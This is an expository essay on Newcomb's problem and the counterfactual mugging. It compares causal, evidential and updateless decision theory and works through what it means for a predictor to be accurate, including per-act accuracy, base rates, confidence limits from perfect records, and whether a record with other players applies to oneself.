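# How to state and test a predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem and the counterfactual mugging

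## What are Newcomb's problem and the counterfactual mugging?

Newcomb's problem and the counterfactual mugging are thought experiments in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among acts when it is uncertain of their outcomes. Each involves a Predictor, an agent that forecasts your choice and sets your payoffs based on that forecast. The physicist William Newcomb devised the first in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Vladimir Nesov posted the second in March 2009 on LessWrong, an internet forum whose members call the Predictor Omega. Philosophers and forum writers have mostly used the two cases to argue over which theory of rational choice is correct. Both cases rest on the premise that the Predictor is reliable, which these arguments mostly take for granted.

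### Newcomb's problem

A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and you keep the contents of whatever you take.

The order of events matters. The Predictor first examines you and predicts what you will do. If it predicts that you will one-box, it puts the million in the opaque box, and if it predicts that you will two-box, it leaves that box empty. You then choose. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) adds two conditions that older statements often leave unstated. Nobody can change the contents afterwards, and you have ample time to think once the Predictor has finished, since any earlier thinking might have influenced the prediction. Nozick restated the rules in 1974 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a *Scientific American* column that Martin Gardner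 had turned over to him. He included the rule that the Predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects you to base your choice on a random event, such as a coin flip. You know all of these rules when you choose.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for one-boxing is a calculation of expected utility, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the Predictor is right with probability R about people who one-box and also about people who two-box (one of several things "accuracy" might mean). One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × R on average, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − R). At R = 0.9, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff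 whenever R exceeds 0.5005, so the argument does not require a nearly infallible Predictor.

The argument for two-boxing appeals to dominance, the principle that you should choose an act if it does better than the alternative in every possible state of the world. The Predictor has already acted, so the million is either in the box or not. Two-boxing gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not, so you are $1,000 better off either way. Nozick imagined a version in which the far side of the opaque box is transparent and somebody has been looking into it for a week before you choose, and he saw no significant difference between this and the original problem.

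Nozick considered the natural reply that dominance reasoning goes wrong when the states depend on the acts, and he thought it insufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the reply with a student who does not study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He is mistaken because studying makes passing more likely. Nozick described a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their middle thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The man would prefer an academic career, but he reasons that choosing one would be evidence that he has the gene, and so he becomes a baseball player. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The choice of career is evidence about who the father was but has no influence on it. On this view, whether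 dominance reasoning applies depends on whether the act affects the state, and in Newcomb's problem it does not. Nozick added that a parallel case cannot settle the matter on its own, since whatever makes one case clear and the other hard may also be a reason for deciding them differently.

Most of his readers were not persuaded. In the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 correspondents favoured one-boxing and 37 favoured two-boxing. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four argued that the Predictor could not exist, and five proposed some way of cheating.

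Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are solving different problems. On their account, the one-boxer holds fixed the probability of each prediction given each choice, while the two-boxer treats choice and prediction as statistically independent. No single probability model can do both if the Predictor has any skill, so Wolpert and Benford conclude that the story is underspecified. Neal objects that assuming independence removes the defining feature of the case, the Predictor's skill. This seems right. A two-boxer can accept that choices and predictions are correlated and still deny that the choice causes the prediction, just as the man in Nozick's example can accept that scholars tend to carry the gene.

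### The counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have handed over the $100 on tails. Omega is perfectly honest, and it can work out what you would have done if asked, even if it never asks.

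Consider the arrangement from before the toss. If you are going to refuse, no money changes hands on either side of the coin and your expected gain is zero. If you are going to pay, the expected gain is

−$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950.

That is a very good bet, and anyone offered it in advance should take it. But you only hear of the game after the coin has landed tails. The calculation gave heads a probability of one half, and for you that probability is now zero, which leaves only the $100 loss.

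Nesov ruled out the easy reasons to pay. You did not know about the game beforehand, so you could not have signed a contract that charged you $1,000 for refusing, which would have made paying cheaper than refusing. You will never meet Omega again, so you have no reputation to build. The coin is deterministic, so a reader who believes in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics can't assume that a parallel self collects the $10,000. According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, people generally agree that you should commit to paying if you get the chance to do so beforehand, and disagree only about what to do if you never had that chance.

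Commenters on the original post argue both sides of this dispute. One defends paying by imagining the opposite case, where Omega tells you that you would have had $10,000 if you had not been the kind of person who refuses. You would then wish you were the kind who pays, and being that kind of person means paying when the coin lands tails. Another answers that nobody in the story faces those odds, because the coin has already landed and handing over $100 does not raise the chance of getting $10,000.

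A third commenter offers an everyday version. A lottery has two tickets left at $100 each, one of which must win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one on your behalf. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Several people felt that you owe it to him. Others noticed two differences from Nesov's game. Your continuing friendship with Bob is a reason to pay that you don't have with Omega, and nothing in the story makes your winnings depend on whether you would have repaid him after a loss. That dependence is central to Nesov's game, where it works through a prediction.

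### Rival acts and rival outcomes

In both problems some of the possibilities that the Predictor deals with exclude each other, but they do so for different reasons.

In Newcomb's problem, the alternatives are two acts. A person on a single occasion either one-boxes or two-boxes, and their own choice rules out the other act. The Predictor forecasts that choice. The person chooses soon afterward, and anyone who knows what was in the box can then see whether the forecast was correct.

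In the counterfactual mugging, the alternatives are the two outcomes of a coin flip, which you cannot influence. On heads, Omega predicts how you would have answered a request that it will not make, and uses that prediction to decide whether to pay you. On tails, Omega makes the request, but your payoff does not depend on a prediction. The prediction about what you would do on tails therefore affects your payoff only on heads. Because Omega never makes the request on heads, ordinary play does not show whether the prediction was correct when it matters.

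This also changes who gains from being predictable. The LessWrong entry distinguishes "all-upside" from "mixed-upside" cases. In Newcomb's problem, someone with a settled disposition to one-box gives up the extra $1,000 but gets the million. In the counterfactual mugging, someone who pays Omega on tails loses $100, and any benefit of being disposed to pay goes to the person they would have been if the coin had landed heads.

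Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a card game that they regard as equivalent to the counterfactual mugging, but that needs no superhuman being or unexplained offer. Alice receives a card at random, high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob faces separate penalties that give him an incentive to state his honest estimate, and he knows very well how Alice thinks. If Alice shows a low card, p falls to 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she holds a high one. She therefore loses 50 cents a round on average. If she never shows her card, Bob can do no better than p = ½, and she loses 25 cents every round. Hiding a low card is like paying Omega on tails, because Alice loses 25 cents she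 could have avoided, in return for a smaller loss in the case where she draws a high card.

### Three theories and their verdicts

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they cause. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) writes this as choosing the act d with the highest value of E[U | do(d), observations], where U is utility and "do" means imagining that the act is set from outside, without treating it as a clue to anything earlier. In Newcomb's problem, CDT two-boxes because nothing you do now can put money in the box. In the counterfactual mugging, it refuses to pay Omega because, after tails, paying only loses you $100.

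Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by the utility you would expect given that you do them. Its formula, E[U | d, observations], drops the "do", so it takes into account whatever an act is evidence for, even if the act doesn't cause it. EDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem because one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there. But it recommends refusing to pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging, because once you have seen tails, paying is no longer evidence of any gain.

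Updateless decision theory (UDT) follows the policy that is best according to the beliefs you held before any observation. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation you might face, so UDT ranks whole policies rather than single acts. Wei Dai first set out the idea in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, with the mugging as his first example. UDT one-boxes and also pays Omega, because the policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 before the toss and UDT does not re-evaluate it after the coin lands tails.

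| | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | two-box | refuse |
| EDT | one-box | refuse |
| UDT | one-box | pay |

EDT and UDT both one-box in Newcomb's problem, but they disagree when both boxes are transparent and the Predictor puts in the million if it expects you to one-box on seeing it. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, EDT then takes both boxes, because you can already see what is in them and your choice gives you no new evidence about their contents. UDT still one-boxes because it does not condition on what it has observed. This is what "updateless" means, and it is also why UDT pays in the counterfactual mugging.

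The verdicts in the right-hand column also depend on timing. A note in LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* assumes that Omega scans the agent in detail at some moment and runs a simulation from the scan. A CDT agent will accept a binding commitment to pay if it is offered before the scan, since the decision then affects the simulation, but will refuse one offered afterward, even if the result of the toss is still unknown. An EDT agent that regards its decision as correlated with the simulation will accept until it learns that the coin came up tails. Under either theory, an agent that would otherwise refuse may pay if it takes seriously the possibility that it is the simulation, since its answer could then be the one that earns the $10,000. Neal reaches a similar result for Newcomb's problem. He holds that only a simulation of your thoughts could predict you almost perfectly, and that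 CDT itself recommends one-boxing in such a case.

None of the three theories has won general acceptance. Critics of CDT usually object that one-boxers end up rich. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, CDT's defenders reply that the problem happens to reward irrationality. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee all the situations that might arise. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) suspects that the debate has stalled partly because authors claim that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance.

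The word "reliable" has received less scrutiny than "rational", although both the one-boxer's calculation and Nesov's $4,950 depend on the predictor being reliable. Nozick supplies some evidence, since his Predictor has correctly predicted the choices of other people who faced the same two boxes. Nesov stipulates, without giving evidence, that Omega can compute what you would have done. Dai's imagined decision-maker is an AI, which can inspect the program that predicts it and try to judge that program's accuracy. A person whom Omega stops in the street cannot do this. What would make "the Predictor is reliable" true of each of these Predictors, and how could anyone find out?

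## What does it mean to call the predictor 90 per cent accurate?

Nozick (1969) wrote that you have "enormous confidence" in the Predictor's power to predict your choices, but he gave no figure for its accuracy. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, supply one for their calculation by describing a Predictor that has been correct 90 per cent of the time. They then set the probability of a "one box" prediction, given that you take one box, at 0.9. This is a different claim. The record covers everyone who has played, while the conditional probability covers only those who one-boxed, so a Predictor can have been right 90 per cent of the time and still have been wrong about every one-boxer.

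### Three ways to count correct predictions

Suppose we have records of many people who have played. Among the one-boxers, let a be the number whom the Predictor expected to one-box and b the number whom it expected to two-box. Among the two-boxers, let c be the number whom it expected to one-box and d the number whom it expected to two-box.

Overall accuracy is the share of all predictions that turn out correct, whatever people chose:

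P(correct) = (a + d) / (a + b + c + d).

Accuracy by act is the share of correct predictions among people who made a given choice. It has two values, one for each choice:

P(predicted one | took one) = a / (a + b)

P(predicted two | took two) = d / (c + d).

One can also start from the prediction and ask how often people went on to do what the Predictor expected. This could be called accuracy by prediction, and it too has two values:

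P(took one | predicted one) = a / (a + c)

P(took two | predicted two) = d / (b + d).

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Of 1,000 players, 950 two-box and 50 one-box. The table gives the results for three Predictors. One predicts two-boxing for everybody, and each of the other two is as accurate for one-boxers as for two-boxers.

| | Always says "two boxes" | Right about 60% of each group | Right about 90% of each group |
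|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers expected to one-box (a) | 0 | 30 | 45 |
| One-boxers expected to two-box (b) | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Two-boxers expected to one-box (c) | 0 | 380 | 95 |
| Two-boxers expected to two-box (d) | 950 | 570 | 855 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy for one-boxers | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy for two-boxers | 100% | 60% | 90% |
| "One box" predictions that came true | none made | 7% | 32% |
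| "Two boxes" predictions that came true | 95% | 97% | 99% |

The Predictor that always predicts two-boxing has the highest overall accuracy, 95 per cent, but no skill. It never fills the opaque box, so every one-boxer gets nothing and every two-boxer gets $1,000. The 60 per cent Predictor is much less accurate overall, but 30 of the 50 one-boxers find the million, against 380 of the 950 two-boxers. One-boxers therefore average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000. Under EDT, that difference is a reason to one-box, and the 95 per cent Predictor provides no such reason.

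The last column shows that this Predictor is usually wrong when it predicts "one box", even though it is right about 90 per cent of one-boxers. Two-boxers outnumber one-boxers by 19 to 1, so the tenth of two-boxers it misjudges is a larger group than all the one-boxers. Similarly, when a disease is rare, most positive results from a good test can come from healthy people.

Which figure matters depends on what you know and what you want to find out. In Newcomb's problem you are considering an act and do not know the prediction, so EDT needs the probability of the prediction given the act. The onlooker in Nozick's variant can see whether the money is there and wonders what you will do, so they need accuracy by prediction. An onlooker who knew only the table and saw a full box prepared by the 90 per cent Predictor should still expect you to take both boxes.

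### Where the evidential threshold comes from

Let p be the chance that the Predictor says "one box" about someone who one-boxes, and q the chance that it says so about someone who two-boxes. EDT values the two acts as follows:

one-boxing: $1,000,000 × p

two-boxing: $1,000 + $1,000,000 × q.

One-boxing has the higher average payoff when p − q is greater than 0.001, which means the chance of a "one box" prediction must be more than a tenth of a percentage point higher for one-boxers than for two-boxers. Nothing else about the Predictor affects the comparison, so p need not be high. If the Predictor predicts "one box" for 2 per cent of one-boxers and 1 per cent of two-boxers, it is wrong about 98 per cent of one-boxers, but they still receive $20,000 on average, while two-boxers receive $11,000.

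When the Predictor is equally accurate about both groups, p is R and q is 1 − R. The condition becomes 2R − 1 > 0.001, or R > 0.5005, the threshold given earlier. In the *Scientific American* column that Gardner handed over to him, Nozick reported that many readers who had written in would one-box provided the probability of a correct prediction was at least 0.5005, and that they "see no problem at all". He pointed out that they were treating the value of money as proportional to its amount.

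The threshold depends on the prizes, since p − q must exceed the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Neal notes that if the large prize is only ten times the small one, the Predictor must be right more than 55 per cent of the time. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick held in the 1990s that even resolute two-boxers would one-box if the transparent box contained only $1, and that nearly all one-boxers would two-box if it contained $900,000. He inferred that nobody is completely confident in either argument. The inference is fair for two-boxers, because CDT recommends two-boxing even for an extra $1. It is weaker for one-boxers, because with $900,000 in the transparent box the threshold rises to 0.95. At an accuracy of 0.9, EDT then recommends two-boxing as well, so a one-boxer may switch without doubting the argument for one-boxing.

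Slate also argues that the Predictor does not have to be very accurate "to make the paradox work". Readers of *Scientific American* favoured one-boxing by about 5 to 2, so an ordinary person could be right about more than 70 per cent of them by always predicting one-boxing. The arithmetic is correct, but this Predictor does not produce the paradox, because it fills the box for everyone. That makes p and q both 1, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. Slate then imagines a psychologist who improves the score by recording how left-handers, Republicans or people with doctorates tend to choose. Such a Predictor would fill the box more often for people from groups that tend to one-box, so p and q would differ.

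Equal accuracy for both acts is an additional condition, and a Predictor may have to give up correct predictions to meet it. Suppose that, among the 1,000 players, it recognises all 950 two-boxers but only 10 of the 50 one-boxers. Its overall accuracy is 96 per cent. To become equally accurate about both groups, it could change a random four-ninths of its "two boxes" predictions to "one box". It would then predict about 56 per cent of each group correctly, so its overall accuracy would also fall to 56 per cent, even though it had the same information about the players. Neal allows the Predictor to randomise for this purpose and says that it sometimes has to. EDT recommends one-boxing in both cases.

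### Why causal decision theory ignores the figure

CDT uses a different probability, m, which is how likely you think it is that the million is in the box, without assuming that you will choose one way or the other. In Neal's version of the calculation, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × m and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × m + $1,000. Because m is the same for both choices, two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever m is, which is the dominance argument again.

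The Predictor's accuracy can still affect m. Suppose that it predicts correctly for 90 per cent of one-boxers and 90 per cent of two-boxers, and that you are sure you will two-box. You should then think there is a 10 per cent chance of a million in the box. CDT and EDT both value two-boxing at $101,000. The two theories differ about one-boxing, the act you are sure you won't perform. CDT values it at $100,000, because one-boxing would not make the million any more likely to be there. EDT values it at $900,000, because that is what one-boxers receive on average.

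The economist William Bamberger made a similar point in his letter to *Scientific American*. He complained that the one-boxer compares the average winnings of two groups of people, when the question is what each option would pay a given individual. Nozick agreed that this was the problem but did not think it settled anything, since one still has to decide which probabilities the individual should use. A one-boxer will say that the group averages are the best available estimate of what each option would pay you, and a two-boxer will deny this for cases where the act does not influence the state.

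Schmidtz and Wright give the accuracy figure more weight than CDT's formula does. If all they knew for certain was that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers roughly $100,000, they would one-box, because they could not rule out that the choice influences the prediction. They would take both boxes if they knew it had no such influence. On this view, a causal reasoner can treat high accuracy as a possible sign of influence, but only if the problem does not rule influence out. Nozick's version rules it out, or at least sets backward causation aside.

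### Levi's objection and Neal's reply

You cannot work out p − q from the Predictor's overall accuracy alone. Levi (1975) bases an argument on this in *Newcomb's many problems*. According to Neal, Levi understood "highly accurate" to mean that the probability of a correct prediction is close to 1, and argued that this leaves the solution indeterminate because EDT requires accuracy for each act, which high overall accuracy does not guarantee when many more people choose one way than the other.

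If 50 of 1,000 players take one box and the other 950 take two, a predictor that always says "two boxes" is right 95 per cent of the time. So is a predictor that recognises all 50 one-boxers but misjudges 50 of the two-boxers. With the first predictor, one-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get $1,000. With the second, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers average about $53,600. A player who is told only "95 per cent" can't tell which predictor they face, but evidential decision theory recommends taking two boxes with the first and one box with the second.

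Schmidtz and Wright report that, in the same paper, Levi observed that a natural way to express "right 90 per cent of the time" is as accuracy by prediction, meaning that 90 per cent of those whom the Predictor expects to one-box do so. He proved that this does not entail 90 per cent accuracy for one-boxers. The two rates can differ enough to reverse EDT's verdict. For example, the Predictor might predict one-boxing for only 10 of 100,000 players, nine of whom one-box, and two-boxing for the other 99,990, of whom 89,991 two-box. Each kind of prediction is right 90 per cent of the time. But 9,999 of the players expected to two-box took one box, so only 9 of the 10,008 one-boxers found the million. One-boxers average $899 and two-boxers $1,011. If the Predictor had predicted each act equally often, the same 90 per cent would have meant 90 per cent accuracy for each act, and one-boxers would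 have been far richer.

The problem is often drawn as a table with columns for "the Predictor is correct" and "the Predictor is mistaken", rather than "predicted one" and "predicted two". Writing 90 per cent above the "correct" column applies it to both rows, which is legitimate only if the Predictor is as likely to be correct about a one-boxer as about a two-boxer. The table makes this assumption easy to miss, but Nozick noticed that he was relying on it. When he described the table in 1974, he inserted "let us assume" where he treated the Predictor's success as independent of the act.

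Neal replies in a footnote that it is natural to require accuracy by act. This measures the Predictor's skill, and it does not change merely because one choice is more popular. He includes the requirement in his statement of the problem. He admits that the figures for one-boxers and two-boxers could differ somewhat, but makes them equal for simplicity.

This is surely the right way to set up the thought experiment. Newcomb's problem is interesting because EDT and CDT disagree about it, and they cannot disagree about a Predictor that makes the same prediction for everyone. But Neal's reply does not help someone who has been given a track record instead of a definition. If the record shows only that 95 per cent of predictions were correct, Levi's complaint still applies, and the remedy is to ask for separate results for one-boxers and two-boxers.

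Failing that, it would help to know how many people chose each way. Suppose that overall accuracy is 96 per cent and that 5 per cent of the 1,000 players one-box. The Predictor then made 40 mistakes. Even if all of them concerned one-boxers, 10 of the 50 one-boxers still found the million, for an average of $200,000, while the two-boxers got $1,000 each. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing however the mistakes are distributed. In general, overall accuracy is enough to determine what EDT recommends once the Predictor does slightly better than it would by always naming the more popular choice. EDT can still recommend one-boxing when the Predictor does worse than that, as it does with the 60 per cent Predictor, which is far less accurate than a constant guess.

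### Do the two sides use different probability models?

*What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* contains a more radical claim about accuracy, which is that it is irrelevant to the paradox. It rests on the two probability models that Wolpert and Benford attribute to the two sides. With y for your choice and g for the Predictor's guess, the one-boxer, whom they call Fearful, breaks down the joint probability as

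P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y).

Here the Predictor sets P(g | y), which is accuracy by act, and you set P(y). The two-boxer, whom they call Realist, breaks it down as

P(y, g) = P(y) × P(g),

where you again set P(y), but the Predictor sets only P(g), the chance of each guess regardless of what you do.

In Fearful's model, Wolpert and Benford make one-boxing the right answer only if the prediction algorithm is accurate enough, but they claim that accuracy makes no difference to the conflict between the models. Suppose that the Predictor is right about each act with the same probability, and that this probability is above one half. They prove that choice and guess can then be independent only if you are certain to choose one particular way. The 60 per cent Predictor, for example, predicts one-boxing for 60 per cent of one-boxers and 40 per cent of two-boxers, so as long as there are some of each,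 a person's choice carries information about the guess. The same would be true at 51 or 99 per cent. They conclude that arguments over whether the Predictor is perfect are a distraction.

Neal objects that Realist's model leaves out the Predictor's skill. The model treats choice and guess as independent, so p equals q. The same is true of a Predictor that says "two boxes" to everyone, and against that Predictor EDT also recommends two-boxing. Realist's model therefore does not represent the dispute between EDT and CDT. A two-boxer does not have to adopt the model either, because CDT's calculation uses only m and does not imply that one-boxers and two-boxers find the million equally often.

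Wolpert and Benford are still right, more narrowly, that a claim about the Predictor's accuracy is partly a claim about the players. If you take both boxes with probability ¾ whatever the Predictor has guessed, no Predictor can be perfectly accurate about you. Stipulating a given accuracy therefore also rules out some ways people might choose.

### How accurate do authors take the Predictor to be?

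There is no agreed figure, and Neal collects several from the literature. The philosophers Ahmed, Arntzenius and Gallow each describe a Predictor that is 90 per cent reliable, although Ahmed also calls his "highly accurate" and says elsewhere that it has "almost always" been right. Ahmed and Price use 95 per cent. Slate uses 99 per cent, as do lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), which usefully state the figure separately for each act: if you one-box, the box is 99 per cent certain to hold the million, and if you two-box, it is 99 per cent certain to be empty. The forum post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* gives a record instead of a percentage, with Omega right on all 100 observed occasions.

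The next table shows what EDT makes of these levels, on the assumption that each applies equally to both acts.

| Accuracy for each act | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Who uses the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $510,000 | $491,000 | Neal, to show how low the one-boxer's argument reaches |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 | Nozick, who presumed that everyone would two-box |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 | Schmidtz and Wright; Ahmed; Arntzenius; Gallow |
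| 95% | $950,000 | $51,000 | Ahmed and Price |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | Slate; MIT OpenCourseWare |

Nozick thought that the problem required an accuracy much higher than 0.5005. He called it crucial that the Predictor is almost certain to be correct, and he presumed that if the probability were only 0.6, "each of us would choose to take what is in both boxes". Neal, a two-boxer himself, thinks that Nozick was wrong about how people would behave and that many would still one-box. Letters that Nozick read a few years later support Neal, since a large number of the correspondents said that they would one-box at any accuracy down to 0.5005, including 0.6. These correspondents enjoyed the puzzle enough to write in and had no money at stake, so their answers are only weak evidence about what most people would do, but they do show that "each of us" was too strong.

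Somebody who one-boxes at 99 per cent and two-boxes at 60 per cent, as Nozick expected one-boxers to do, is not simply maximising expected dollars, because one-boxing still has the higher expected payoff at 60 per cent, by $199,000. They might dislike the 40 per cent risk of leaving with nothing, or they might be treating the percentage as a clue to how the Predictor works. Slate's author openly lets his choice depend on how the Predictor works. He would take both boxes against a human Predictor who relied on statistics about groups, even a highly accurate one. He would probably take one box against a genie or a genuine clairvoyant, out of concern that his choice might affect the prediction after all.

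Newcomb himself did not insist on a perfect Predictor, according to Benford, who worked with him. Neal excludes perfection because he doubts that it is physically possible and because, even if it were, a player could hardly be certain of facing a perfect Predictor. He does see an advantage in very high accuracy, because it makes it harder to regard yourself as an exception. If the Predictor is right about 90 per cent of people, you might reasonably suspect that some unusual trait puts you among the other 10 per cent. At 99.99 per cent, you would have to believe that you are the one person in ten thousand it gets wrong.

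## Does a record with other people tell you how well you are predicted?

Nozick's evidence for the Predictor's accuracy is its record. It has been right about other people who faced the two boxes, many of them similar to you. It has also often predicted your choices correctly in other situations and, as far as you know, has never been wrong about you. So you have some idea of how well it predicts you in other situations and how well it predicts other people in this one, but you have to infer how well it predicts you in this one.

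Leslie (1991) removes the need for this inference by imagining a player who has faced the boxes 20,000 times, often choosing at the last moment and as randomly as he could. A "Professor Laplace" has predicted him correctly every time. Neal thinks that each person should probably play only once, because someone who expects to play again has an extra reason to one-box now: to look like a one-boxer next time. Under that rule, the record has to come from other people.

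### What a perfect record proves

In the forum post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Omega has been right on all 100 observed occasions. If its true error rate is e and its errors are independent of each other, the chance of such a run is (1 − e)^100. At an error rate of 3 per cent this comes to 4.8 per cent, so a Predictor that bad would seldom produce a record that good. The usual convention is to reject any error rate that would have produced the record less than 5 per cent of the time. After n correct predictions out of n, the highest error rate that survives is

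e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3 divided by n. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles, gives Omega a shorter record of 67 experiments without an error.

| Correct predictions, with no errors | Highest error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 67 (Arbital) | 4.4% |
| 100 (the forum post) | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 20,000 (Leslie) | 0.015% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

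An accuracy of 99.99 per cent would therefore take about 30,000 faultless predictions to establish.

These limits apply to overall accuracy, but EDT needs the accuracy for each act. If 95 of the 100 players two-boxed, the five one-boxers show only that the error rate for one-boxers is below 45 per cent, while the limit for two-boxers is 3.1 per cent. A Predictor at both limits would predict one-boxing for about 55 per cent of one-boxers and 3 per cent of two-boxers, and that gap is still easily large enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. But a record with no one-boxers, however long, contains no evidence about how accurately one-boxers are predicted.

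Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, add that the success must be lawlike. They defend one-boxing, but they would take both boxes if the Predictor had merely made lucky guesses, because past luck is no reason to expect more of it. Someone who guessed by tossing a coin would get 100 predictions in a row right less than once in 10^30 attempts, so luck is not a serious explanation of that record. Luck becomes a serious explanation if somebody selected the record. Among a million people who guess by tossing coins, about one will be right 20 times in a row, and a promoter who introduces you only to that person has given you no evidence of skill.

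The calculation also assumes that the 100 players are a random sample from a group you belong to. Suppose that 2 per cent of the population reason about these choices as you do, and that the Predictor is wrong about all of them and right about everybody else. A random sample of 100 people has a 13 per cent chance of including nobody who reasons as you do, in which case the record is perfect. The 3 per cent limit would be correct for a randomly chosen member of the population, but the Predictor would always be wrong about you.

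### From other players to you

Neal deals with this gap by separating two claims. The first concerns an outside observer, who looks at the frequencies and finds that the Predictor is right with probability R about one-boxers and about two-boxers. The second, which he labels condition (k), concerns you while you are deliberating:

Pr(correct | you one-box, B) = Pr(correct | you two-box, B) = R.

B stands for everything you know that might bear on how predictable you are. It could include that you live in Paris, that you hated your decision theory course, that you have a headache, or that you are leaning towards one box but want to think more. Condition (k) requires that, given your choice, none of this changes the chance that the Predictor is right about you.

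EDT needs the condition because it uses the decider's own probabilities. If you know something that makes you unusually hard to predict, the familiar comparison of $900,000 with $101,000 doesn't apply to you.

Neal likens the two claims to the philosopher Ellery Eells's 1981 distinction between "Type-A" beliefs, about a randomly selected player, and "Type-B" beliefs, about the particular person making the decision. Only Type-B beliefs should guide the decision. A record with other people supports Type-A beliefs, but it supports Type-B beliefs about you only with the further premise that you are typical.

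Eells argued that rational players who know their own beliefs and desires will regard their act as independent of the prediction, so EDT would recommend two-boxing too. Neal replies that this holds only if all the players are perfectly rational. They would then all make the same choice, which would be trivial to predict. In a real population, people follow different decision rules and some make mistakes, so you can still learn something about yourself from your choice that you could not learn from your beliefs and desires.

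The premise that you are typical can easily fail, as in a game-show story by Viger and colleagues. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99 per cent of the time, interviews two contestants. The first, a single working parent of three, takes one box and wins the million. The second is a graduate student in philosophy, whose classmates have just scoffed at the first contestant for passing up $1,000. The host asks whether Cassandra knew about her studies, and she says Cassandra asked her about nothing else. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and is glad to leave with $1,000 rather than nothing.

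The story is meant to favour one-boxing, but Neal points out that the student is not facing Newcomb's problem. She knows what Cassandra asked and has heard what philosophy students think, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Given what the student knows, Cassandra's prediction is almost certainly right if the student two-boxes and almost certainly wrong if she one-boxes. EDT therefore advises her to take both boxes, as it would if she could see inside them, even if the 99 per cent record is genuine.

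The story also fits poorly with the argument it introduces. Viger and colleagues compare a decision to a golf swing, in which a golfer must follow through to hit the ball well, even though the follow-through comes after the ball has gone. They think a rational person's choice follows from the same psychological make-up that the Predictor examined, so a player should not treat the choice and the contents of the box as independent. They allow that the player may be unaware of the signs that reveal her choice. But the student in this story knows which sign Cassandra used, and taking one box would not change it.

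Neal tries to fix the story by making the student a newcomer who has not heard her classmates' opinions. If she thinks of herself as a typical philosophy student, her own choice is evidence of what philosophy students do, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But if she used to be a military intelligence officer, as Neal also supposes, she may suspect that Cassandra can be right about 99 per cent of philosophy students without having any idea what a former intelligence officer will do.

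### When your own plan gives the prediction away

A player can also know too much about their own method of choosing for the Predictor's record to apply to them. Neal imagines that everybody randomises. Half the players one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the Predictor can always tell which half a player belongs to. It predicts one-boxing for the first half and two-boxing for the second. Of every 1,000 players, 400 in the first half and 100 in the second take one box, so the Predictor correctly predicts 80 per cent of one-boxers and, by symmetry, 80 per cent of two-boxers.

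An observer who saw only this record would value one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. But suppose that you are a player and have settled on one-boxing with probability 0.8. You can deduce that the Predictor has put you in the first half and filled the box. It will turn out to be right if you one-box and wrong if you two-box, so the two probabilities in condition (k) are 1 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.8. Before you randomise, your chance of being predicted correctly is still

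1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8.

Neal therefore considers a weaker condition, that nothing you know should change the overall chance that the prediction is correct. This example meets that condition, but the condition is too weak to support the argument for one-boxing, because a player who knows that the box is full gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. If everyone in the first half acted on this, their probability of one-boxing would no longer be 0.8, and the Predictor's record would get much worse.

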